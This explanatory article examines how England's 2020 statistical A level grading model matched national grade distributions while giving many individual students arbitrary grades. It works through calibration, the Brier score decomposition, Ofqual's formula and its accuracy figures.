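# When an automated judgment is right on average but arbitrary for individuals

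## What does "right on average, arbitrary for the individual" mean?

In August 2020, students in England received A level grades, which decide university entry at 18, calculated by a statistical model. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, had designed the model after the government cancelled exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Nina Bunting-Mitcham, a student at New College, Stamford, held an offer from the Royal Veterinary College. Her teachers had predicted ABB in biology, chemistry and psychology, but she got three Ds. On a radio programme, the schools minister, Nick Gibb, told her that drops of three grades were rare and that hers "should not have happened", as the BBC's *A-levels and GCSEs* reported. Within days the government abandoned the model, and the BBC's *'They have really embarrassed themselves'* reported that she had her original grades back and could become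 a vet after all.

It is hard to say what she would have scored in a real exam. Teachers' predictions tend to be optimistic, and ABB may have been generous, although she had earned As and Bs in her mock exams, according to Gulf Times' *Downgraded A level students stage protest*. But Gibb's explanation, "imperfections somewhere in the system", does not explain why she got a D in chemistry. Nationally, the results looked fairly normal. The share of A level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, according to Ofqual's interim report on that summer, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. That was more than in a typical year, but far less than if teachers' own grades had been used. Laura Ashe, an admissions tutor at Oxford, told the BBC that Ofqual had made the national spread look right but still could not show that it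 had given "the right grades to the right people".

Any procedure that judges many people at once can produce a believable overall pattern and still give some people results that no one can justify to them. This can happen with exam models and with AI systems that mark essays or score the output of other AI systems. People use "accurate" to mean several different things, and separating them helps explain how this happens.

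### Calibration, distribution matching and individual accuracy

*Calibration* means that predictions agree with outcomes over a group. For example, about 70% of the cases to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance turn out positive. *Distribution matching* means making the overall spread of results equal a target spread, regardless of who gets which result. *Individual accuracy*, the only one of the three that concerns particular people, is how often, or how closely, the judgment of a case matches the correct judgment of that case.

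In 2020, Ofqual tried to achieve both distribution matching and individual accuracy. The education secretary had directed it to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's own first stated aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. A procedure can match the distribution perfectly and still give many students the wrong grades.

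Suppose that 100 students take a subject and 40 of them deserve an A. The exam board knows only how many deserve an A, so it draws 40 names from a hat and gives those students As. The number of As is exactly right. On average, 16 of the 40 As go to students who deserve them (40% of 40), and 36 of the 60 students refused an A don't deserve one (60% of 60). So 52 of the 100 students get the correct result, 24 deserve an A and miss it, and 24 get an A they did not earn.

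The number of correct results could be much higher or lower without any change in the distribution of grades. If x of the 40 As go to students who deserve them, the number of correct results is 20 + 2x, which ranges from 20 when no deserving student gets an A to 100 when all 40 do. Anyone who checks only the national totals cannot tell these cases apart. A board that refused everyone an A would be right about 60 students, eight more than the lottery, even though no one would accept its distribution of grades.

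Now suppose that instead of grades, the board gives every student a 40% chance of deserving an A. Of the 100 students, 40 do deserve one, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish those 40 from the other 60.

### Splitting the error

Forecasters measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Let p_i be the forecast for student i, and let y_i be 1 if the student deserves an A and 0 if not. Over N students,

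BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. Under the flat 40% forecast, the 40 deserving students contribute (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 each and the other 60 contribute 0.4² = 0.16 each, so the average is 0.24.

The score splits into parts once we group together all the students who received the same forecast. Say that group k has n_k students and forecast p_k, that a share a_k of the group deserves an A, and that the share among all N students is a. Inside the group, the average squared error is (p_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k): the squared distance of the forecast from the group's true share, plus the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over all the groups, that within-group variance equals the total variance, a(1 − a), minus the variance between groups. Putting this together gives the decomposition that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, credits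 to Murphy's work of 1973:

BS = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Squared error equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from what happened in each group. Resolution measures how well the forecaster has sorted the cases, meaning how much outcomes differ between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of As, so no forecaster can change it. Siegert calls the first term reliability, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

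Good sorting can cancel all of the uncertainty term, even though the term itself doesn't change. Statisticians often call the term irreducible, which can mislead. Whether good sorting is possible depends on how predictable the events are. If rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, no forecaster could get the score below 0.25 in the long run.

One more procedure for the example illustrates the terms. The 100 students come from two schools of 50. At the first school 30 students deserve an A, and at the second 10 do. The board gives every student at the first school a 60% chance of an A and every student at the second a 20% chance.

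| Procedure | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% or 20% chance, by school | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Correct result for each student | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 40 As by lot, 16 of them deserved | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The top three procedures all have zero calibration error, but their resolution ranges from zero to the maximum. A board that reports perfect calibration could therefore have any resolution in that range. The forecast by school improves on the flat one and is equally well calibrated, but it gives the strongest and weakest students at a school the same chance.

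*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the same point with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively. A forecaster who gave 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones would have the opposite problem, separating the days perfectly but giving the wrong probabilities. Those forecasts are easy to correct afterwards by replacing each one with how often it rained on the days it was given. The same correction can't improve the constant 50% forecast, because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

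Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can use a randomised procedure to guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish real expertise from an uninformative procedure. Foster and Hart would not use calibration to decide who is an expert, but they still think it is worth having. They are right, because a forecast of 70% is more useful if the event happens 70% of the time when that forecast is given.

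Distribution matching leaves a different gap, and a rearrangement of the same score shows where. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, writes it as three terms, none of which can be negative:

BS = (σ_F − σ_Y)² + 2σ_Fσ_Y(1 − ρ) + (μ_F − μ_Y)²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts F and the outcomes Y, and ρ is the correlation between them. An A counts as a forecast of 1 and a refusal as a forecast of 0. If a board gives exactly 40 As, whoever gets them, the means are equal and so are the standard deviations. The outer two terms are then zero, and the score is 0.48 × (1 − ρ). If the As are assigned by lottery, ρ is 0 on average and the average score is 0.48. If all 40 As went to the wrong students, ρ would be −2/3 and the score 0.80. Who gets which grade affects only ρ, so no check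 on the overall spread of grades can detect whether the As went to the right students.

### Where arbitrariness comes from

A result is *arbitrary* when it would have differed under a change irrelevant to the person's merits, such as a rerun, an equally good model or a different school. A result can be wrong without being arbitrary. For example, a student who revised the wrong topic may get a lower grade than their ability deserves, but everyone can see why.

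Repeating a judgment reveals random noise. Ofqual accepts that in any year the questions may happen to suit one student and not another of the same ability. Marks also depend on the examiner. *Two and a half cheers for Ofqual's 'standardisation model'*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, simulates ten economics students with marks from 55 to 64. In the simulation, most of the marks changed when a different examiner marked each script. Such errors tend to cancel over a large group, so a national average can look steady while individual grades vary by chance.

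Rerunning a model does not expose arbitrariness in the choice of model, because a fixed model returns the same answer every time. Suppose two models each judge 90 of the 100 students correctly and award exactly 40 As, but make their ten mistakes on different students. They are equally good by any average, but 20 students' results depend on which model the designer picked. According to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, Ofqual compared 11 candidate algorithms in 2020. It chose mainly on predictive accuracy and even treatment of different groups, but also considered how easily four exam boards could run the model and how easily schools could follow it. Those last two considerations are sensible for a regulator but unrelated to how much chemistry a student knows.

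A judgment can also be arbitrary for an individual because it depends on facts about other people. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) worked through a class of 27 in which the model predicted that 2.30% of students would get a U, the fail grade. That is about 0.6 of a student, but one whole student got the U. The prediction was based on how earlier students at the school had done and on the earlier results of the class as a whole, not on anything that student had written.

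The analyst Dennis Sherwood anticipated this in June. In a remark that HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* quotes, he suggested that it would be more honest for the boards to send each school a ration of grades to fill in with names, such as 4 A*s, 10 As, 15 Bs and so on for 53 geography students. Under a ration, giving one student an A means a classmate gets a B instead. A student's grades also depended on how past students at the school had done. Leah Glenday, the first pupil at her Essex school to get an offer from Cambridge, fell from a predicted A*AA to ABB, and told reporters that her school had "never been high-achieving", as Gulf Times reported. Her case alone cannot show how much the school's record lowered her grades, but the model did use that record, and she had no way to change it.

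### How statistics enter grades in a normal year

Figures about other people go into English exam grades every year without this result. The difference lies in what those figures move.

In a normal year, students sit exams and examiners mark them. If a subject has coursework, teachers mark it to the exam board's criteria. A moderator then re-marks a sample of the school's work, and the board may adjust the marks of everyone at the school to correct for generous or strict marking. Classmates' work can therefore affect a student's coursework mark a little, but each student's total mark is still for work they did.

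The board must then decide how many marks earn an A. Papers differ in difficulty, so the boundary is lower after a hard paper and higher after an easy one, as HEPI's *Understanding A level and GCSE results* describes. Senior examiners find it hard to judge this adjustment from students' scripts. Work on an easier paper tends to look better, and two students can reach the same total in quite different ways, so the scripts may not show which of two adjacent marks should be the boundary, according to *Maintaining standards in summer 2019*.

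To help with that fine choice, the boards use a statistical prediction. It rests on the principle that if this year's students resemble an earlier year's, their results should be similar too, which is usually called *comparable outcomes*. Ofqual's interim report describes the method for A levels. Analysts divide the students of a reference year into ten equal groups by their average grade at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16, and record what share of each group got each A level grade. They then apply those shares to the current students. In Ofqual's made-up example, 75% of the top group got an A or better, falling in even steps to 30% of the bottom group. On those figures, the prediction would be 52.5% at A or above if the current students were spread evenly over all ten groups, and 65% if they were spread evenly over the top five.

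Exam boards use the prediction as a guide when they set a grade boundary, but they can depart from it. The current rules, in Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026), use 2023 as the reference year for A levels. In most subjects, a board must give a full explanation if its results at grade A or E differ from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance is 3 percentage points for an entry of 501 to 1,000 students, 2 points up to 3,000, and 1 point above that. Ofqual sets no tolerance for very small entries, because predictions for them are unreliable. Examiners must also read scripts around the suggested boundary and compare them with the standard of the previous summer, as Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026) requires. Boards use predictions only for the key A level grades (A*, A and E), and space the other boundaries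 arithmetically between them.

Statistics can be used to move a grade boundary for a whole country. Each year a sample of 16-year-olds at more than 330 schools takes a short test with questions like those in the GCSEs, which Ofqual uses to check whether attainment is really changing. According to Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026), the maths results by August 2026 showed a sustained improvement on 2017 at grade 7, and Ofqual told the exam boards to set the upper maths boundaries lower than they otherwise would have. Every pupil near those boundaries benefited equally, whatever school they went to.

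Ofqual's *Levelling the playing field* (2017) states that the predictions work at the level of the cohort, so they don't predict any one student's grade. Ofqual's *GCSE marking and grading* (2015) adds that individual students may do better or worse than their earlier results suggest. A student gets an A if their mark reaches the grade boundary. The cohort's earlier results help to set that boundary, which is the same for everyone who sat the paper, but the mark comes from the student's own script. A student with poor GCSEs, at a school that has never had an A in the subject, still gets an A by reaching the boundary.

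GCSEs in 2026 are a good test of this, because schools' past results did go into the grading. GCSE predictions normally start from pupils' test scores at age 11. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) notes that those scores are missing for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts, and the Ofqual rules for 2026 instead have boards base predictions on the combined results of schools in 2024. Unlike in 2020, the schools' results affected only b. Pupils with the same mark on the same paper still got the same grade, whether their school was weak or strong.

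When exams returned to normal in 2023, the government's Education Hub's *A Level and T Level results day* (2023) told students that only their marks had determined their grades, which is slightly overstated. A student one mark below the A boundary might have had an A if the rest of the cohort had had better GCSEs, or if a different examiner had given the extra mark. But the cohort affects everyone who sat the paper in the same way, and its effect matters only to students close to a boundary.

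In 2020 there was no m. Ofqual compared its standardisation of teachers' grades to the ordinary moderation of coursework, and the purpose was similar, since some schools had been more generous than others. But a moderator can look at students' work. According to the BBC's *Why did the A-level algorithm say no?*, the 2020 model had the order in which teachers ranked their students and the share of each grade that the school could expect. It therefore had to infer from other students' records much of what exam scripts show in other years.

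## How did England's 2020 grading algorithm work?

The mathematics in the 2020 model mostly calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. Almost none of it dealt with individual students, who received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

### The instruction and what schools sent in

On 31 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, issued a formal direction under a 2009 Act to Ofqual's chief regulator (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*). He asked for a common standard across schools and a national spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) then barred exam boards from using their own methods to calculate results.

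Schools and colleges ("centres") sent the exam boards two judgments about each student in each subject. The *centre assessment grade* was the grade the school thought the student would most likely have achieved if the exams had taken place. The rank order placed the student among those with the same centre assessment grade. *Understanding how grades will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020), a guide from the exam board Pearson, gives an example with five students on an A, ranked 1 to 5, and four on a B, ranked 1 to 4. The boards joined these rankings into a single list, with the lowest A just above the highest B.

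Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students more than the grades they predicted. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for each of six students gets every grade wrong but still puts all six in the right order. Research on teachers' estimates suggested roughly this pattern. About a third of estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low, but the correlation between estimated and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85 in recent studies. Comparing two students is also easier than comparing one student with an abstract idea of a grade B, which may differ from teacher to teacher.

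Ofqual interviewed teachers after they had submitted their grades, and almost all said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one student, but across the country these predictions would have put 37.7% of A level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

The evidence for the ranks is a little weaker than those correlations suggest. If a study pools students from many schools, part of the correlation comes from differences between schools, so the correlation may overstate how well a teacher can order one class. Most of the studies also looked at grades predicted for university applications. And teachers had to rank one student above another even when they could not tell them apart. Ofqual made an exception only for entries of more than 500 in GCSE English language and maths, where the boards treated students with lower grades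 in groups of ten.

Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) ruled out challenges to a student's centre assessment grade or rank, on the grounds that nobody was better placed to judge than the student's own teachers. It also withheld the exact details of the model until results day, because some schools might otherwise have worked out their results early.

### Why the model predicted classes

Lowering every school's grades by the same amount would have been the simplest correction. It would have restored the national total, but the most generous schools would have kept most of their advantage, and schools that had graded cautiously would have lost out.

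Ofqual also rejected the opposite extreme, a model that would predict each student's grade from that student's own earlier results. GCSE results correlate with A level results at between 0.57 and 0.71, which is useful for predicting a group's results but too weak to determine one student's grade. Such predictions would also have overridden the teachers' ranks, and Ofqual thought that grading people purely on historical data might be "akin to profiling".

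The algorithm therefore predicted a spread of grades for each school in each subject, and teachers ranked the students within each class. The rankings only partly address the worry about profiling. They brought in human judgment about the students themselves, but they determined only the students' order. The number of As available still depended on historical data, most of it about other people.

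### The nine steps

Ofqual called its choice the direct centre-level performance model. For each A level subject at each school, the exam boards had to:

1. Take the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and find the share of students who got each grade or better. Call this share c.
2. Build a national table showing how students in each tenth of the GCSE range had done in the subject. It is the same kind of table that the boards use for comparable outcomes in a normal year.
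3. Apply the table to the school's past students, to find the share who would have got each grade or better if they had done as well as similar students nationally. Call this p.
4. Apply the table to this year's students in the same way. Call the result q.
5. Find what share of students had usable GCSE records, both this year and in the past, and take the lower of the two shares. Call this r.
6. Combine the four numbers into a prediction for the school, P.
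7. Give out provisional grades in rank order, so that the shares match P as closely as whole students allow.
8. Convert each student's position into an "imputed" mark.
9. Set national cut-scores on those marks, which fix the final grades.

For GCSEs, the boards used one or two years of past results and measured prior attainment by pupils' test scores at age 11.

The formula in step 6, which the boards applied separately at each grade, is

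P = c + r(q − p)

The algorithm starts with the school's past results, c. If this year's students had the same spread of GCSE results as their predecessors, q equals p and the school gets the same results again.

The difference q − p measures how much stronger or weaker this year's intake is than the earlier ones. Using q alone would have treated every school as average. The model subtracts p so that it keeps whatever the school had previously achieved above or below the national pattern and adjusts only for the change in students.

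The last term, r, is the share of students with GCSE records, and it sets how much of that adjustment is applied. If only 60% of students have records, the school gets 60% of the adjustment, because those students may not represent the whole class. If no students have records, r is 0 and P equals c.

Centre assessment grades do not appear anywhere in the formula.

### A school with 35 students

Ofqual works through an example of a school with 35 entrants this year and 89 over the previous three. At grade C, 66 of the 89 past students had reached the grade or better, so c is 74.2%. Students with similar GCSEs nationally would have managed 62.6%, which means that the school had been doing well. This year's intake is stronger, and the national table puts it at 68.1%. GCSE records exist for 31 of the 35, a lower share than among the past students, so r is 31/35, or 0.89. The prediction is then

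P = 74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6) = 79.1%

and 79.1% of 35 is 27.7, so 28 students get a C or better. The other grades work in the same way. All the percentages below are for the grade or better.

| Grade | Past results (c) | Past students at national rates (p) | This year's students at national rates (q) | Prediction (P) | Students out of 35 | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
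| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 7.8 | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 16.6 | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 27.7 | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 32.3 | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 33.9 | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 | 35 |

Ofqual's report gives the share of past students with an A or better as 19.1% in one place and 19.7% in another. The correct figure is 19.1%, or 17 of the 89 students. The report also gives two values for q at that grade, 22.5% and 22.2%. The prediction is 22.4% with the first pair of figures and 22.7% with the second, and eight students get an A or better in both cases.

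The students ranked 1 to 3 get an A* because 7.9% of 35 is closer to three than to two. The fourth student gets an A even if she is just as good as the third.

The model predicts that 3.1% of the class, or 1.1 students, will fail, so the student ranked last, in 35th place, gets a U. Four of the 89 past students failed, and this year's slightly stronger intake lowers the expected share, but not to zero. The teachers may have given this student a D, and they may have been right. Perhaps nobody at the school would have failed this year. The school had no way to reflect that in its ranking, because someone had to be ranked last and the calculation had already set the grade for that place.

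### Imputed marks and national cut-scores

The grades in the table are provisional. Adding up the predictions of thousands of schools need not give the right national total, so the boards needed a way to move some students up or down a grade. For this they turned ranks into marks, with 100 marks to each grade. An E started at 100, a D at 200 and so on up to an A* at 600. The formula is

X = 100 × [k + (P_k − (R − 0.5)/n) / (P_k − P_k+1)]

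where R is the student's rank, n the size of the class and k the provisional grade, numbered from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*. P_k is the predicted share of the class at that grade or better, and P_k+1 is the share at the next grade up or better (zero if there is none).

The student ranked 17th of the 35 is the last to get a B. For this student, (17 − 0.5)/35 is 47.1%, the predicted share at B or better is 47.5%, and the predicted share at A or better is 22.4%. The fraction is therefore 0.014, and the mark is about 401, just above the boundary. The model predicted 16.6 students at B or better and the school got 17, so the 17th student gets a B because of rounding. The 18th student gets a C, with a mark of about 392.

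The boards then pooled the marks for each subject across the country. They set each cut-score so that the share of students above it was as close as possible to the national prediction. If the national cut-score for a B rose from 400 to 402, the 17th student would drop to a C. If it fell to 392, the 18th would get a B. The student in 35th place has an imputed mark of 46, so the cut-score for an E would have to fall by more than half before that student passed.

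Unlike an exam mark, an imputed mark depends on the student's rank and the rounding at that school. The formula spaces students evenly within each grade, so the marks of two students ranked next to each other in a grade differ by the same amount whether the gap in their ability is tiny or very large.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide when there are few of them, or when few students sit the subject this year. Ofqual measured the size of an entry by the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

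H = 2 / (1/n_cur + 1/n_hist)

Here n_cur is the number of students this year and n_hist is the number over the past years. Their harmonic mean, H, stays close to the smaller number and can never exceed twice that number. For a class of 3 at a school with 300 past students, the ordinary average is about 150, but H is only 5.9. The low value makes sense because a long history does not make the results of three students predictable.

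If H was below 5, the students got their centre assessment grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone decided how many of each grade there were. In between, Ofqual blended the two:

P′ = w × f + (1 − w) × P, where w = (15 − H)/10

and f is the share of the class at each grade or better according to the teachers. Schools with no past entries in a subject counted as having an H of 0, so their students also got the teachers' grades.

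If a school's A level classes stay the same size and it has three years of past results, H is 1.5 times the class size. Classes of three or fewer then get the teachers' grades, classes of four to nine get a blend of the teachers' and the model's grades, and classes of ten or more get the model's grades.

The blend applies to the class as a whole. Suppose a class has 8 students this year and had 24 in the past, so H is 12 and w is 0.3. The teachers give four of the eight students (50%) an A, while the model predicts 25%. The blended figure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 25 = 32.5%, or 2.6 students, which rounds to three. The fourth-ranked student gets a B despite the teachers' A, although that A helped raise the total from two to three.

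Ofqual wrote that it would be "indefensible to statistically standardise when the number of students is very small". The lower threshold of 5 came from a technical note by Mike Cresswell, who examined when a difference between the teachers' grades and the model's could count as evidence of generous or harsh grading. He used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard check for whether paired values differ systematically. With five pairs, the chance that all five differences point the same way by luck alone is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. No result from five students can therefore reach the usual 5% significance level, even if the teachers gave five top grades and the model predicted five fails.

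This is a good argument against adjusting very small classes, but it shows only the class size at which one particular test starts to be useful, not that the adjustments became reliable at six students or at sixteen. The upper threshold was a compromise. Ofqual simulated generous teachers' grades on 2019 data and found that thresholds of 1 and 10 would raise the share of A level grades at A or above by 0.43 percentage points, 5 and 15 by 0.89, and 10 and 20 by 1.51. Higher thresholds protected more students from weak statistics but kept more of the teachers' overly generous grades. On 2019 entries, the chosen thresholds of 5 and 15 would have given about 5% of A level students their teachers' grades and about another 15% a blend of teachers' and statistical grades.

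Ofqual also considered a smoother rule, which would have given the teachers' grades a weight of 6/(H + 6). The school with 35 entrants has an H of about 50, so its teachers' grades would have counted for roughly 11%. Ofqual rejected this rule because it wanted grades for larger entries to depend on the statistics alone, and under the rule the teachers' weight never reaches zero.

Ofqual could have offset the generous grades in small classes by marking down everyone in larger classes, which would have kept the national totals fixed. It let the totals rise instead, so students in larger classes were no worse off in absolute terms. They were still at a disadvantage when they competed with students from small classes for the same university places.

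### What could change a student's grade

In a class large enough for the full model, these facts had the following effects:

| Fact | Effect on the student's grade |
|---|---|
| Place in the teachers' rank order | Direct |
| Centre assessment grade | Only through the rank order |
| Mock exams and coursework | Only through the teachers' judgment of rank |
| The student's own GCSEs | Only through the prediction for the whole class |
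| Classmates' GCSEs | Through the prediction for the whole class |
| The school's results from 2017 to 2019 | Direct |
| An upward trend in those results | None |
| What the student would have written in the exam | None, except as far as the teachers foresaw it |

Moving the top student on a school's B list to the bottom of its A list would have no effect, because the combined order would stay the same.

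Ofqual left out trends in schools' results because they seldom last. In an analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. Predicting improvement would therefore be unwise in general, but leaving it out disadvantaged students at schools that really were improving.

In *Standardising grades in summer 2020* (2020), a fact sheet for schools, Ofqual discussed high-attaining students at schools with weaker records and explained that the model would take account of a stronger intake. It also accepted that some students would have done better or worse in real exams, and pointed them to exams in the autumn.

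Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject this year and had 60 over the past three years. Six of the 60 got an A and none got an A*. One of this year's students has GCSE results in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers give her an A* and rank her first. The other 19 students and all 60 past ones are in the fifth-highest tenth. Everyone has GCSE records, so r is 1. H is 30, so the teachers' grades have no weight.

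In the national table from Ofqual's example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth tenth. So p is 0.5%, and q is (36.1 + 19 × 0.5)/20, or 2.28%. Since c is zero, P is 1.78%, which is 0.36 of a student. This rounds to no A*s, so she gets a provisional A.

Her GCSEs do affect another student's grade. In the same table, 78.6% of students in the top tenth and 6.7% of those in the fifth tenth get an A or better. Her GCSEs therefore raise the predicted share of the class at that level from 10% to 13.6%, or from 2 students to 2.7. The class gets a third A, which goes to the student ranked third, who would otherwise have had a B.

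Her imputed mark is about 594, so she would get the A* after all if the national cut-score fell by six marks or more. That depends on results across the country rather than on her.

Several other changes would have given her a provisional A* without making her any better at the subject. If three of the 60 past students had got an A*, the prediction would have been 6.8%, or 1.4 students, and the one A* would have gone to her. She would have got her teachers' grade if she had been in a class of three with nine past students, or if she had been a private candidate, someone who enters through a school without really being taught there. Ofqual left private candidates out of the calculation and put them back into the rank order afterwards. A private candidate ranked above everyone else got the centre assessment grade, provided it was at least as high as the next student's.

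The same calculation could also help a student. If a school had no past fails and its intake was similar to earlier years, the weakest student in a large class was very unlikely to fail, however little work they had done.

### The ten alternatives

All eleven models that Ofqual tested predicted the distribution of grades at each school, then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. The models differed only in how they made the prediction. Three, including the one Ofqual chose, were versions of the direct method. Five predicted students' marks from their earlier results, pooled the marks within each school and reassigned them in rank order. The other three predicted each student's chance of getting each grade and added up those chances across the school.

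To compare the models, Ofqual used each one to predict the 2019 results from earlier data and counted how often the predicted grade exactly matched the real one. Teachers had not ranked students for 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual marks. This was a fair way to compare the predicted spreads of grades, but it could not show how mistakes in the rankings would affect each model's accuracy.

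The direct methods did well in all the subjects Ofqual examined most closely, including A level biology, French, drama and religious studies. They were also among the most consistent across schools of different sizes and with different past results. One other method, multilevel logistic regression, had comparable accuracy. It estimates the chance of each grade while allowing schools to differ.

The direct method was also more practical. The boards had to produce results for up to 157 qualifications at once, and some of the regressions would not converge, so the software could not produce a stable answer. The direct method needs only tables and arithmetic, and Ofqual considered it more intuitive. Ofqual shortlisted two versions to check on different groups of students: the standard version and one that gave less weight to a school's history when past entries were small. It chose the standard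 version and added the small-class rule.

Another model might not have helped the outstanding student either. The simplest alternative ignored differences between schools and added up each student's chance of a grade, based on national patterns. With the figures from Ofqual's table, her class would have had an expected 0.46 A*s, which rounds to zero. Under the direct method, the class needed a second student with GCSEs as good as hers. The prediction would then have been 0.71 A*s, which rounds to one, and the A* would have gone to whichever of the two the teachers ranked first.

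## How accurate were the 2020 grades for individual students?

The 2020 exams never took place, so the best evidence of the grades' accuracy comes from Ofqual's test of the model on data from 2019, when the real grades were known.

### The test on 2019 results

The model did best in history, where 67.9% of the calculated grades were exactly right, and worst in Italian, where only 26.7% were. These are some of the 55 A level subjects that Ofqual tested:

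| Subject | Candidates | Exact match | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Latin | 1,103 | 52.6% | 91.5% |
| Further mathematics | 13,473 | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics, about 33,000 of the 83,898 candidates would have had a different grade, about 3,300 of them by more than one grade. Across all 55 subjects, weighted by the number of candidates, 61% of grades matched. About 287,000 of the 733,000 grades would have been different, about 25,000 of them by more than one grade. Students most often take three A levels. If the errors in a student's subjects were independent, about 23% of students taking three would have had all their grades right.

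Accuracy was generally lower in smaller classes. Small classes are common even in popular subjects. Of the schools and colleges that entered students for biology, two-thirds entered fewer than 25. With every school included, 41 of the 55 subjects had more than 90% of grades within one grade of the real result. When Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, that number rose to 51.

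The test did not include the special rules for small classes, so Ofqual thought some of its figures probably understated accuracy. Those rules relied on teachers' grades, which teachers had not submitted in 2019, so Ofqual had no way to test the accuracy of the grades given to the students the rules were meant to protect.

At GCSE, the match rate was 74.5% in English language and 73.5% in mathematics, but 39.3% in music and 33.7% in dance. Even at the mathematics rate, about 191,000 of the 720,000 candidates would have received a different grade.

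### The assumption that every ranking was right

These figures don't account for teachers' mistakes in ranking students, because Ofqual ranked the 2019 students in its test by their real marks.

With a perfect ranking, a student can get the wrong grade only if the model predicts the wrong number of grades for the class. Suppose it predicts five As and the class really earned seven. The students ranked sixth and seventh then get Bs instead of As, and nobody else is affected at that boundary. More generally, let K_g be the number of students predicted to reach grade g or better, and T_g the number who really did. If we count how many grades each student is out by and add this up over the class, we get

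total error = Σ |K_g − T_g|

The total depends only on the class's predicted and actual numbers of each grade. If these match, the total is zero, however badly the teachers ranked the students.

Some rough arithmetic suggests how much this could matter. Take a class in which half the students deserve an A and half a B, and suppose that the model predicts this split perfectly. If the teachers' judgments and the exam marks follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected share of students on the wrong side of the middle is

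arccos(ρ) / π

with the angle in radians. With the correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 found for teachers' estimates, that would be 18% to 23% of students. In a class of 30, that is between five and seven students on average. Half of them would miss an A they deserved and half would get one they didn't. Ofqual's test would have counted no errors in this class.

The real accuracy in 2020 was probably below the 61% in the test, although these correlations are only a rough guide to how well a teacher can rank one class, and ranking errors can occasionally cancel out errors in the predicted numbers. Ofqual acknowledged that its description of the model's accuracy as broadly comparable with a normal year's depended on "assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

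### How reliable are ordinary exam grades?

For a normal year, Ofqual relied on its own research into marking. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) estimated how often students get the grade that a senior examiner's marking would have given them.

Exam boards monitor their examiners by giving them some answers that senior examiners have already marked, without telling them which ones. The boards call the senior examiner's mark the "definitive" mark, and the difference between it and the examiner's mark shows how generous or strict the examiner was. Rhead and colleagues had about 16.4 million comparisons from summer 2017, nearly all of this kind.

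For each question, they calculated the mean difference μ_i and its variance V_i. They then added these up over all the questions in a qualification:

mean error = Σ μ_i, variance = Σ V_i

The variance formula assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is plausible when different examiners mark them. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a grade for a whole qualification is more reliable than a grade for one of its papers.

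The last step was to calculate how often errors of this size would move a student across a grade boundary. Suppose the standard deviation of the total error is 4 marks and each grade is 10 marks wide. If the errors are normally distributed, a student in the middle of a grade has a 79% chance of getting the definitive grade, while a student right on a boundary has about a 50% chance. If the grades were 20 marks wide, the student in the middle would have a 99% chance. Reliability therefore depends on both how well the exam spreads students out and how consistently examiners mark.

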